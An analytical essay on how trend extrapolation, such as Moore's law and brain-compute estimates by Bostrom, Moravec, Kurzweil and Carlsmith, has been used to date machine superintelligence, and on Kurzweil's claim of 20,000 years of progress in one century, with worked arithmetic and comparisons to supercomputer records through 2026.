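# Forecasting machine superintelligence and the pace of technological change from exponential trends

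## What is being forecast and how a trend becomes a date

Since the 1960s, forecasters have tried to predict when machine superintelligence will arrive, most often by extending a growth curve. They take a quantity that has risen by a steady percentage each year, such as computer speed, and find the year in which it would reach the level they think a superhuman machine needs. Some also use similar curves to predict the pace of technological change, claiming that a short period in the future will bring as much change as a very long period at today's rate. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle how much technology will change in a given period, or vice versa.

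Superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration in progress. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) describes a case in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X and machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt. The machines pass the humans at t = (X − a)/b, but progress never accelerates. Conversely, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, and he traces its acceleration back to sharp edges, fire and the wheel. A reader could accept that curve and still doubt that anybody will build a superintelligent machine this century.

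Many writers connect the two questions by assuming that superintelligent machines will do research and so make it go faster. That may well be right, but it needs its own evidence, and it could be true in some fields but not others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a very large speed-up but concede that drug development and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments, would speed up less than mathematics.

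### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what hardware it runs on and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they do not count because they are not intellects (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). Human-level AI, which can do the intellectual work a human can, is a lower bar.

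An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises ever faster. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine in the twentieth century that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the trend in computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects technological change so rapid that it amounts to a rupture in human history, and the discussion site LessWrong gives his date as 2045.

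Vinge called the event "the Singularity", and other writers have since attached the word to so many ideas that Sandberg lists nine of them. Few people, if any, mean it in the strict mathematical sense of a quantity that becomes infinite, and Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted most of the other meanings into three schools: accelerating change, an event horizon past which nobody can predict anything, and the intelligence explosion. He argued that the mild versions support each other but the strong versions tend to contradict each other. For example, anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that the new machines won't change the speed of chip design. Believers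 in an intelligence explosion deny this. A growth curve may therefore be good enough to date the arrival of superintelligence but useless for predicting the years after it.

A machine with ordinary human abilities that runs much faster than a brain falls awkwardly between human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom calls it "weak superintelligence" and expects it to follow from a few more doublings of processor speed. Vinge doubts that speed alone amounts to much. He suggests that if a dog's mind ran very fast, a thousand years of dog life might still not produce one human insight.

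### Four shapes of growth

Trend forecasts use four kinds of curve. In the formulas below, x₀ is the quantity's value today, g is its growth rate today (0.02 means 2% a year) and t is the number of years from now.

- Exponential: x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt). The growth rate never changes, so the quantity always takes the same time to double, D = ln 2 / g. At 2% a year that is about 35 years.
- Double exponential: x(t) = x₀ · exp[(g/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, at rate c, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.
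- Hyperbolic: x(t) = x₀ / (1 − gt). The growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, and the curve reaches infinity at t = 1/g, which is year 50 for a start at 2%.
- Logistic: x(t) = K / [1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−st)]. Growth is close to exponential while x is small, with s slightly larger than g, and then it levels off below a ceiling K.

If the yearly increase in X is proportional to X raised to a power φ, then, as Sandberg sets out, growth is exponential when φ = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is above 1. Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that faster-than-exponential growth has to reach infinity only if the equation is limited to powers of X. If the increase is instead proportional to X · log X, growth is double exponential, which overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord also doubts that anybody in the field takes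 the infinity literally. A hyperbola can fit a process well for a while before something outside the model stops it.

The table compares the four curves, which all start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The growth rate of the double exponential doubles every 50 years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Shape | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 100 | Year it passes 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
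| Exponential | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.23 | 7.39 | 150 |
| Double exponential | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 2.91 | 75.8 | 81 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5.00 | no value after year 50 | 47.5 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 5.06 | never |

At year 10 the highest and lowest values differ by less than 3%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Yet a forecaster with those ten years of data could predict that the quantity will reach 20 in year 47, 81 or 150, or never, depending on the curve. More data help, but the exponential and logistic curves are still within 5% of each other at year 40.

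Even a straight line fits well at first (it would reach 1.20 in year 10). Kurzweil says people underestimate the future because a short piece of an exponential looks straight, so they project a straight line. But a short piece of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the same reasoning applies to people who project an exponential. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and that the effect that eventually flattens it starts out very small.

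### From a curve to a date

Every trend forecast of superintelligence follows the same steps. The forecaster chooses a quantity, fits a curve to its growth, chooses a threshold, reads off the date when the curve crosses it, and argues that reaching the threshold will bring superintelligence.

Bostrom's paper is a clean example. His quantity is the speed of the fastest supercomputer, which was 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second in December 1997. For its growth he used Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months, or 12 months on the most recent data he had. His threshold is the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The date then takes one line of algebra. A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every D years reaches a threshold Q after

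t = D × log₂(Q / x₀) years.

It takes 6.1 doublings to get from 1.5 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and 16.0 to get to 10¹⁷. Bostrom gives 2004 to 2008 for the lower threshold and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one, with the earlier date in each pair belonging to the 12-month doubling time. (The formula gives 2004 and 2007, then 2014 and 2022, so he seems to have rounded a little late.)

Bostrom thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead, or past 2012. Both of his dates for the upper threshold fall after that, so by his own standard the trend cannot really support them. He relied instead on the range of chip technologies then in development.

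The trend gives a date for a fast enough computer, but getting from there to superintelligence requires a separate argument. Bostrom argued that neuroscience would reveal the basic principles of the brain in about fifteen years (he called this "a wild guess"), that programmers could then copy those principles, and that human-level AIs would soon help to build better ones. Any of these steps could fail even if the hardware date is exactly right. Vinge allowed for some of this. He expected many false starts with the software, so he thought machines would probably wake up only after hardware had become much more powerful than a brain. Bostrom never treated the hardware date as his forecast for superintelligence. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, nine years after his latest date for the hardware.

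### What a wrong threshold costs

Nobody knows the computing capacity of a brain to within a factor of ten, or even of a thousand, which sounds fatal for a forecast built on it. It is less serious than it sounds. Suppose the true threshold is k times the one the forecaster chose. The wait becomes D × log₂(kQ / x₀), and since the logarithm of a product is a sum, this equals

D × log₂(Q / x₀) + D × log₂(k).

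Multiplying the threshold by k moves the date by the doubling time multiplied by log₂(k), whatever the starting value and the original threshold. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so at an 18-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the date by about 15 years. Bostrom pointed out in a note that a tenfold error shifts it by three to five years at doubling times of 12 to 18 months. The threshold matters less when the trend is faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a seven-month doubling time for the length of machine-learning task that AI systems can generally complete, and at that rate a thousandfold error shifts the date by under six years.

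Vinge describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 for researchers to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. One minority believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50, so a ten-million-fold disagreement about the size of the gap changes the date by only 35 years.

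The rule does not cover errors in the doubling time, which scale the whole wait. Bostrom's 16 doublings take 16 years at 12 months each and 32 years at 24 months each. The rule also works only for a true exponential. On the hyperbola in the table, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 delays the crossing by about 18 days, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the fitted date at which the curve reaches infinity. The logistic curve eventually crosses a threshold just below its ceiling but never crosses one just above it.

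### Claims about compressed progress

A claim about the pace of technological change consists of an amount of change, the period in which it occurs, and its cause. The best-known claims differ in all three.

| Source | Amount of change | Period | Average speed-up | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 20,000 years | the twenty-first century | 200 times | technology speeds up its own development |
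| Kurzweil | 100 years | 25 calendar years | 4 times | the same |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 years | ten years | 10 times | AI systems do the research |

Vinge made a similar but looser claim, that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. He did no calculation for it.

Kurzweil's two claims both assume that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, and both count from a fixed date. The 25 years, counted from his essay, end in 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade instead begins when the combined research effort of all AI systems matches that of human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades. Their claim could therefore be right about the speed-up without giving a date for it, and slow progress before AI reaches that level would not count against it.

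The two claims also measure "a century" of progress in different units. Kurzweil counts years of progress at the rate of his own day, and he estimates that the whole twentieth century produced only about 25 such years. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean the developments one would expect by 2125 if technology advanced at roughly the average pace of the last hundred years. If Kurzweil is right about how much the pace rose during the twentieth century, their century of progress is much smaller than his, and the two claims differ by more than the table suggests.

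The evidence on when superintelligence might arrive comes from computer hardware, the long history of population and economic output, the compute used to train AI systems, the measured performance of those systems, expert surveys and the record of earlier predictions. The evidence on the pace of technological change comes from long-run data on individual technologies and from models of what happens to research when AI systems do most of it.

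## Computer hardware projected to the capacity of the human brain

Records of computer speed go back more than a century. A forecast of when hardware will match the human brain also needs an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, which nobody can measure the way engineers measure a computer's speed. Three writers published estimates between 1998 and 2001, ranging from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

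### Three estimates of a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's job is simple enough that robot-vision programs already did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

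Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the shaky step in Moravec's estimate. He scaled by volume, but in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 essay (100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain) give a ratio of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10¹² for the brain. The choice between volume and neuron count therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 100.

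Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the near-even match as support. I don't think

 the check adds much, because nobody has measured that efficiency independently. If a brain did 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about 1 in 30,000, which doesn't seem absurd either for an organ that did not evolve to play chess.

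Bostrom instead estimated the brain's capacity by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second along each synapse and 5 bits per signal, treating each bit as one operation. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He considered this close to an upper bound because the brain seems very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower bound.

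Kurzweil similarly multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he called "conservatively high". Bostrom's unrounded figure is 12.5 times larger because he assumed five times as many connections and five bits per signal, but half the firing rate.

These estimates also differ in how much biological detail they include. Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, while Bostrom's upper figure is for simulating every neuron as a simple unit. Simulating neurons more realistically takes more computing power. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ operations a second. He estimated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹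 operations a second, although his own count of 10¹¹ neurons gives a figure ten times higher. There is no obvious place to stop adding detail, so the threshold depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking, which nobody knew.

### Dates for the fastest supercomputer

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. The dates for 10¹⁷ are a year or two later than the formula gives, probably because he calculated them before rounding his brain estimate. The unrounded estimate, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, is 17.3 doublings from his starting point, which would take until spring 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months and until about the end of 2023 if it doubled every 18 months.

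Computer hardware reached the first threshold on time. Bostrom noted that by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That was still slower than planned. In 2000 and 2001, both he and Kurzweil had expected a Blue Gene machine with 10¹⁵ operations a second in about 2005.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the second threshold in June 2018, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2018). It took first place in TOP500's twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers with 1.22 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The previous leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, had been just below the threshold for two years, at 9.3 × 10¹⁶. In June 2026, TOP500 (2026) ranked another Chinese machine, LineShine, first, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

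| Date | Fastest machine | Operations a second | Doubling time since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1997 | Bostrom's starting point | 1.5 × 10¹² | |
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 13 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | 17 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 23 months |

Bostrom's dates therefore hold up well, even for a threshold crossed in 2018, though he thought Moore's law would stop being a useful guide after 2012. They also hold up with the unrounded figure, since Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Kurzweil was a little too early. He expected a supercomputer to reach his 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2010, but Sequoia, a later record holder that IBM first delivered in 2011, reached only 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

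The doubling time has lengthened throughout. Records arrive in jumps, so the exact figures depend on which machines one picks, but starting the last period with TaihuLight in 2016 gives an even longer doubling time of 26 months. TOP500 noted in 2018 that the combined speed of all 500 machines was growing well below its pre-2013 trend. Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, linked the slowdown to laboratories keeping their machines about twice as long and to computing power becoming concentrated at the top of the list.

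Some of the growth in record speed also came from bigger budgets. Bostrom mentions a US government order for a $94 million machine capable of 3 × 10¹² operations a second, and Carlsmith puts the cost of Fugaku at about $1 billion, including development. Between those two machines, speed per dollar doubled about every 20 months, while record speed doubled about every 15.

The list no longer includes the largest machines. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the November 2026 edition has only 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began, and that combined speed rose by 4.4% in six months. At that pace it would take eight years to double. The chips are going to AI data centres instead. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Epoch AI that the two largest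 sites have as much computing power as 2.1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. The list's slow growth since 2018 therefore partly reflects who buys the hardware, and is poor evidence of a limit on what engineers can build.

### Dates for a $1,000 machine

Moravec didn't expect the first supercomputers with the computing power of a human brain to matter much for AI. He argued that nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. He focused instead on when $1,000 would buy that much computing power, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

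Moravec had changed his predicted date several times by then. In 1974 he thought a brain needed 10¹² operations a second, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still held that electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years. By the mid-1980s, Moravec recalls, he expected 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s he expected 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

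The forecast date moved from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because the assumed budget fell from $3 billion to $1,000. Making up for the smaller budget takes 21.5 doublings of computing per dollar, or 32 years at 18 months each. Raising the computing threshold a hundredfold adds another ten years. Together, the two changes account for 42 of the 46 years.

Kurzweil also tracked what $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and fitted this curve:

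calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations a second. The first term of the exponent grows 3.4-fold every century, which makes the curve a double exponential. Kurzweil explained the shape with a feedback model in which better computers help people design the next ones.

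| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 10.5 months |

The curve reaches the capacity of one brain (2 × 10¹⁶) late in 2023 and that of the human race, which he counts as ten billion brains (2 × 10²⁶), in 2049, matching the years he gives. Elsewhere in the essay he rounds these to 2020 and 2050. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he again gives 2020 for one brain but 2055 for the human race.

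### What $1,000 actually bought

By Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100, a processor for AI work, did about 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2020 and cost about $10,000, which is 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000. Kurzweil's curve gives 10^15.1 for 2020, more than a hundred times as much, and is already above 10¹³ in 2013. Moravec's forecast from the 1980s did much better. The V100 had ten times the speed he had expected of a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, though its price didn't include the rest of the computer.

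These comparisons depend heavily on numerical precision. A computer can store each number in 64 bits, as scientific simulations usually require, or in 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process many more of them each second, and neural networks can work with the lower precision. Summit contains 27,648 V100 chips. Strohmaier gives its peak speed as 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for simulation and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for AI, which is 16.5 times higher. The AI figure works out to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ per chip, so the V100's 10¹⁴ must be a low-precision speed. At 64 bits, $1,000 bought less than 10¹² operations a second.

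Kurzweil made a similar allowance in his data from 2000 onwards, assuming that neural-network calculations cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, particularly on analog electronics. A gain of that size did eventually come, but from lower precision on digital chips. Lux, a US government supercomputer with just over 4,000 AMD processors, performs 3.17 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 64 bits, 2 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits and 4 × 10¹⁹ at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). It is therefore 126 times faster at 4 bits than at 64, so a test of Kurzweil's curve that uses 4-bit speeds already includes his hundredfold allowance.

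Even so, the curve's prediction for 2026 is too high. Each of Lux's processors does about 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second. For $1,000 to buy the 10^17.0 operations a second that the curve predicts, each processor would have to cost about $90, and the whole set less than $400,000. The deal for Lux and a second supercomputer is worth $1 billion. If only a hundredth of that money went to Lux's processors, each cost $2,500, and $1,000 bought 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is a fifth of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain and less than a twenty-fifth of what his curve predicts. If a tenth of the money went to the processors, the prediction is too high by a factor of nearly 300.

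Moravec's lower threshold is much easier to meet. At 4-bit precision, $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations a second if a processor like Lux's costs less than $100,000, which is very likely. At 64-bit precision, the processor would have to cost less than about $800. His date of the 2020s therefore looks right if low-precision arithmetic counts.

It looks wrong for memory, though. Moravec estimated that a brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each synapse, and observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. That ratio has since fallen sharply. Lux has one byte for about every 290 operations per second at 64 bits, and one for every 36,000 at 4 bits. One of its processors is a hundred times faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but it would take about 350 of them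 to match his estimate of the brain's memory.

### Hardware without software

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's threshold in 2005, and no human-level AI followed. Bostrom wrote in October 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years, and he wrote much the same in March 2008.

He had allowed for this, warning that AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer than the owners of the best supercomputers for machines of the same power. He had also guessed that the neuroscience he was counting on would not arrive until 2012. Kurzweil, too, called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected engineers to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design, and to have largely mastered it by 2029.

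Moravec put more weight on hardware than his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, did. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought that a lack of computing power was holding the field back. AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS for decades, and their programs improved when they got more. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

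This is decent evidence that slow computers had held back robot vision. But the sequence ends at 10,000 MIPS, where Moravec admits that "the data fades". His estimate for the human brain is 10,000 times higher, and the brain does much more than see. Blue Gene/L does not settle the argument either. It shows that fast hardware does not produce intelligence by itself, but nobody had claimed that it would. AI researchers never had the machine to themselves, so Moravec could fairly say that his idea had not been tested.

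The forecasters also misjudged which learning methods would produce the software. In 1998 Bostrom thought that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by correcting its errors, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he looked to learning rules closer to the brain's. Developers nevertheless train today's large networks with backpropagation, which takes far more computing than running the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer that could only just run a brain-sized network would be far too slow to train one.

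### A later estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four methods:

- Estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. Bostrom's and Kurzweil's multiplications are simple versions of this.
- Scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did.
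- Divide the brain's energy use by the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which gives an upper limit.
- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, a method he discusses only briefly.

He found it plausible, mostly based on the first method, that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second is enough to match a brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These estimates assume the right software. He cautioned that he was not a neuroscientist, that the field had no consensus, and that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low numbers.

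The older estimates all fall within Carlsmith's range, except Bostrom's before rounding. Moravec's estimate may be about right, but Carlsmith gives less weight to his method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and some recent neural-network models of the retina point to higher figures.

Twenty years of better neuroscience did not narrow the range of estimates much, but faster hardware has made its width matter less. LineShine is already 22 times faster than the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. Reaching 10²¹ operations a second, which he thought unlikely to be needed, would take another 8.8 doublings, or until about 2043 at the recent pace of the supercomputer record. Low-precision machines are well ahead of that schedule. Even if an H100 did only a tenth as many operations a second as one of Lux's processors does at 4 bits, the two largest AI sites would together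 manage about 2 × 10²¹.

A brain-sized program needs memory as well as speed. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections of his simulated brain and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted the brain figure to estimate when it would become feasible to train a brain-sized system. Carlsmith himself was not trying to predict when a fast enough computer would arrive.

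## The claim of 20,000 years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's claim of 20,000 years of progress in one century rests on his premise that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. This rate is much broader than computer speed, which engineers can measure. He calls the principle behind the doubling the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, biological or technological evolution uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so the stages arrive faster and faster.

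### The arithmetic

Suppose that in 2000 the world made one year of progress per calendar year. One way to get almost exactly Kurzweil's figure is to let the rate jump at the start of each decade, to 2 in the first, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same steps give his other claim, a century of progress in 25 calendar years. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the next five years bring another 40, at a rate of eight years of progress per calendar year.

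But a rate that doubles every ten years would normally rise smoothly. In that case the total is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years,

and the first century of progress takes about 30 calendar years. The stepped sum is higher because it gives each whole decade the rate that the smooth curve reaches only at the decade's end. For such a rough claim this hardly matters. The doubling time matters a lot.

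| Doubling time of the rate | Years of progress, 2000–2100 | Rate in 2100 (2000 = 1) | Calendar years for the first century of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 14,800 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 15 years | 2,200 | 102 | 37 |
| 20 years | 890 | 32 | 43 |
| 30 years | 390 | 10 | 52 |

Lengthening the doubling time from ten years to twenty cuts the century's total progress by a factor of more than 16, but it delays the first 100 years' worth of progress by only 13 years. With a ten-year doubling time, half of the total falls in the 2090s, and the first 25 years contribute less than half a percent. Events up to 2026 therefore can't test the 20,000-year figure directly and can only help to estimate the doubling time.

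Kurzweil's own remarks about the past imply a longer one. A steady ten-year doubling would have given the twentieth century only 14 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and it takes a doubling time of nearly 18 years to get the 25 that he estimates. Kurzweil also says that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth, which implies a doubling time of about 20 years or less around 1900. He thinks the doubling time has been shrinking, so these figures are consistent with each other. But if the 18-year average simply continued, the twenty-first century would bring about 1,250 years of progress. (If the doubling time kept shrinking below ten years, 20,000 would be too low.)

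### The feedback model

Kurzweil backs the law with a small mathematical model, which covers only computing. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = bV. Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so

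W = W₀ · e^(abt),

and V grows exponentially along with it, doubling every ln 2/(ab) years.

The growth rate of computing power itself rose during the twentieth century, so he adds a second ingredient: spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V. Writing k for abN₀, this gives dW/dt = k · e^(gt) · W. Dividing by W and integrating gives

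V = V₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a true double exponential. The growth rate is k · e^(gt), which rises exactly as fast as spending does.

Kurzweil prints a different answer, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). The exponents multiply, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential in t squared, whose growth rate rises linearly. He calls it a double exponential, which describes the correct solution but not his formula. His fitted curve for computing power, however, is a double exponential, so it matches the corrected model.

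However, this fit suggests that extra spending on computing raised the growth rate much less than the model assumes. The growth rate on the fitted curve rises by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. Spending must therefore have grown by only 1.2% a year for the model to match the curve, yet the century began with a few census tabulators and ended with a mass market in personal computers. If spending had grown by even 5% a year, the model's growth rate would have risen more than a hundredfold over the century.

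The exponential result also follows from an assumption of constant returns: twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power, which makes knowledge accumulate twice as fast. Kurzweil calls the first half of this conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. If instead V = aW^p and spending is constant, the exponent p plays the part of Sandberg's φ, and growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p = 1/2, knowledge grows with the square of time and computing power grows linearly. Changing one exponent in Kurzweil's feedback loop therefore produces the "intuitive linear view" that he wrote his essay to refute. If spending grows exponentially in that case, computing power eventually grows exponentially too, but only as fast as the budget. Whether the feedback loop produces acceleration therefore depends on the returns, which can only be determined from data.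 The model also doesn't produce a ten-year doubling time for technology as a whole.

### Milestones on a log-log chart

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each tick stands for ten times as many years as the one before. The points fall close to a straight line.

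The points form a straight line when the gap between each event and the next stays the same fraction of the earlier event's age. One of the lists dates the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals first appeared, to 430 million years ago and the next milestone, the first mammals, to 210 million, a gap of 220 million years. It dates the industrial revolution to 225 years ago and the next milestone, modern physics, to 100, a gap of 125 years. In both cases the gap is a little over half the earlier event's age.

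The list comes from the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from 13 sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important, so the complexity that each adds is

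ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the gap that follows. His complexity is therefore only the gap turned upside down. A milestone with another one 50 years behind it counts as twice as complex as a milestone with a gap of 100 years, whatever the two events were.

The data are sparsest for the twentieth century, where they matter most. Of the twelve lists that other people had made, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered that century, and its calendar format made the recent dates imprecise. Modis added a list of his own, partly to fill this gap.

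### Runaway or bell curve

Modis plotted complexity against each milestone's position in the sequence and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and its peak, where change is fastest, was at about 1990. He also concluded, from only 27 gaps between milestones, that the universe is roughly halfway through its life.

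The exponential's horizontal axis shows milestones rather than years. Each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so the future gaps are 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3.0 years and so on, which add up to about 25 years. An infinite number of milestones would have arrived by about 2021. In calendar time the trend is a hyperbola, which is much more extreme than a rate that doubles every ten years.

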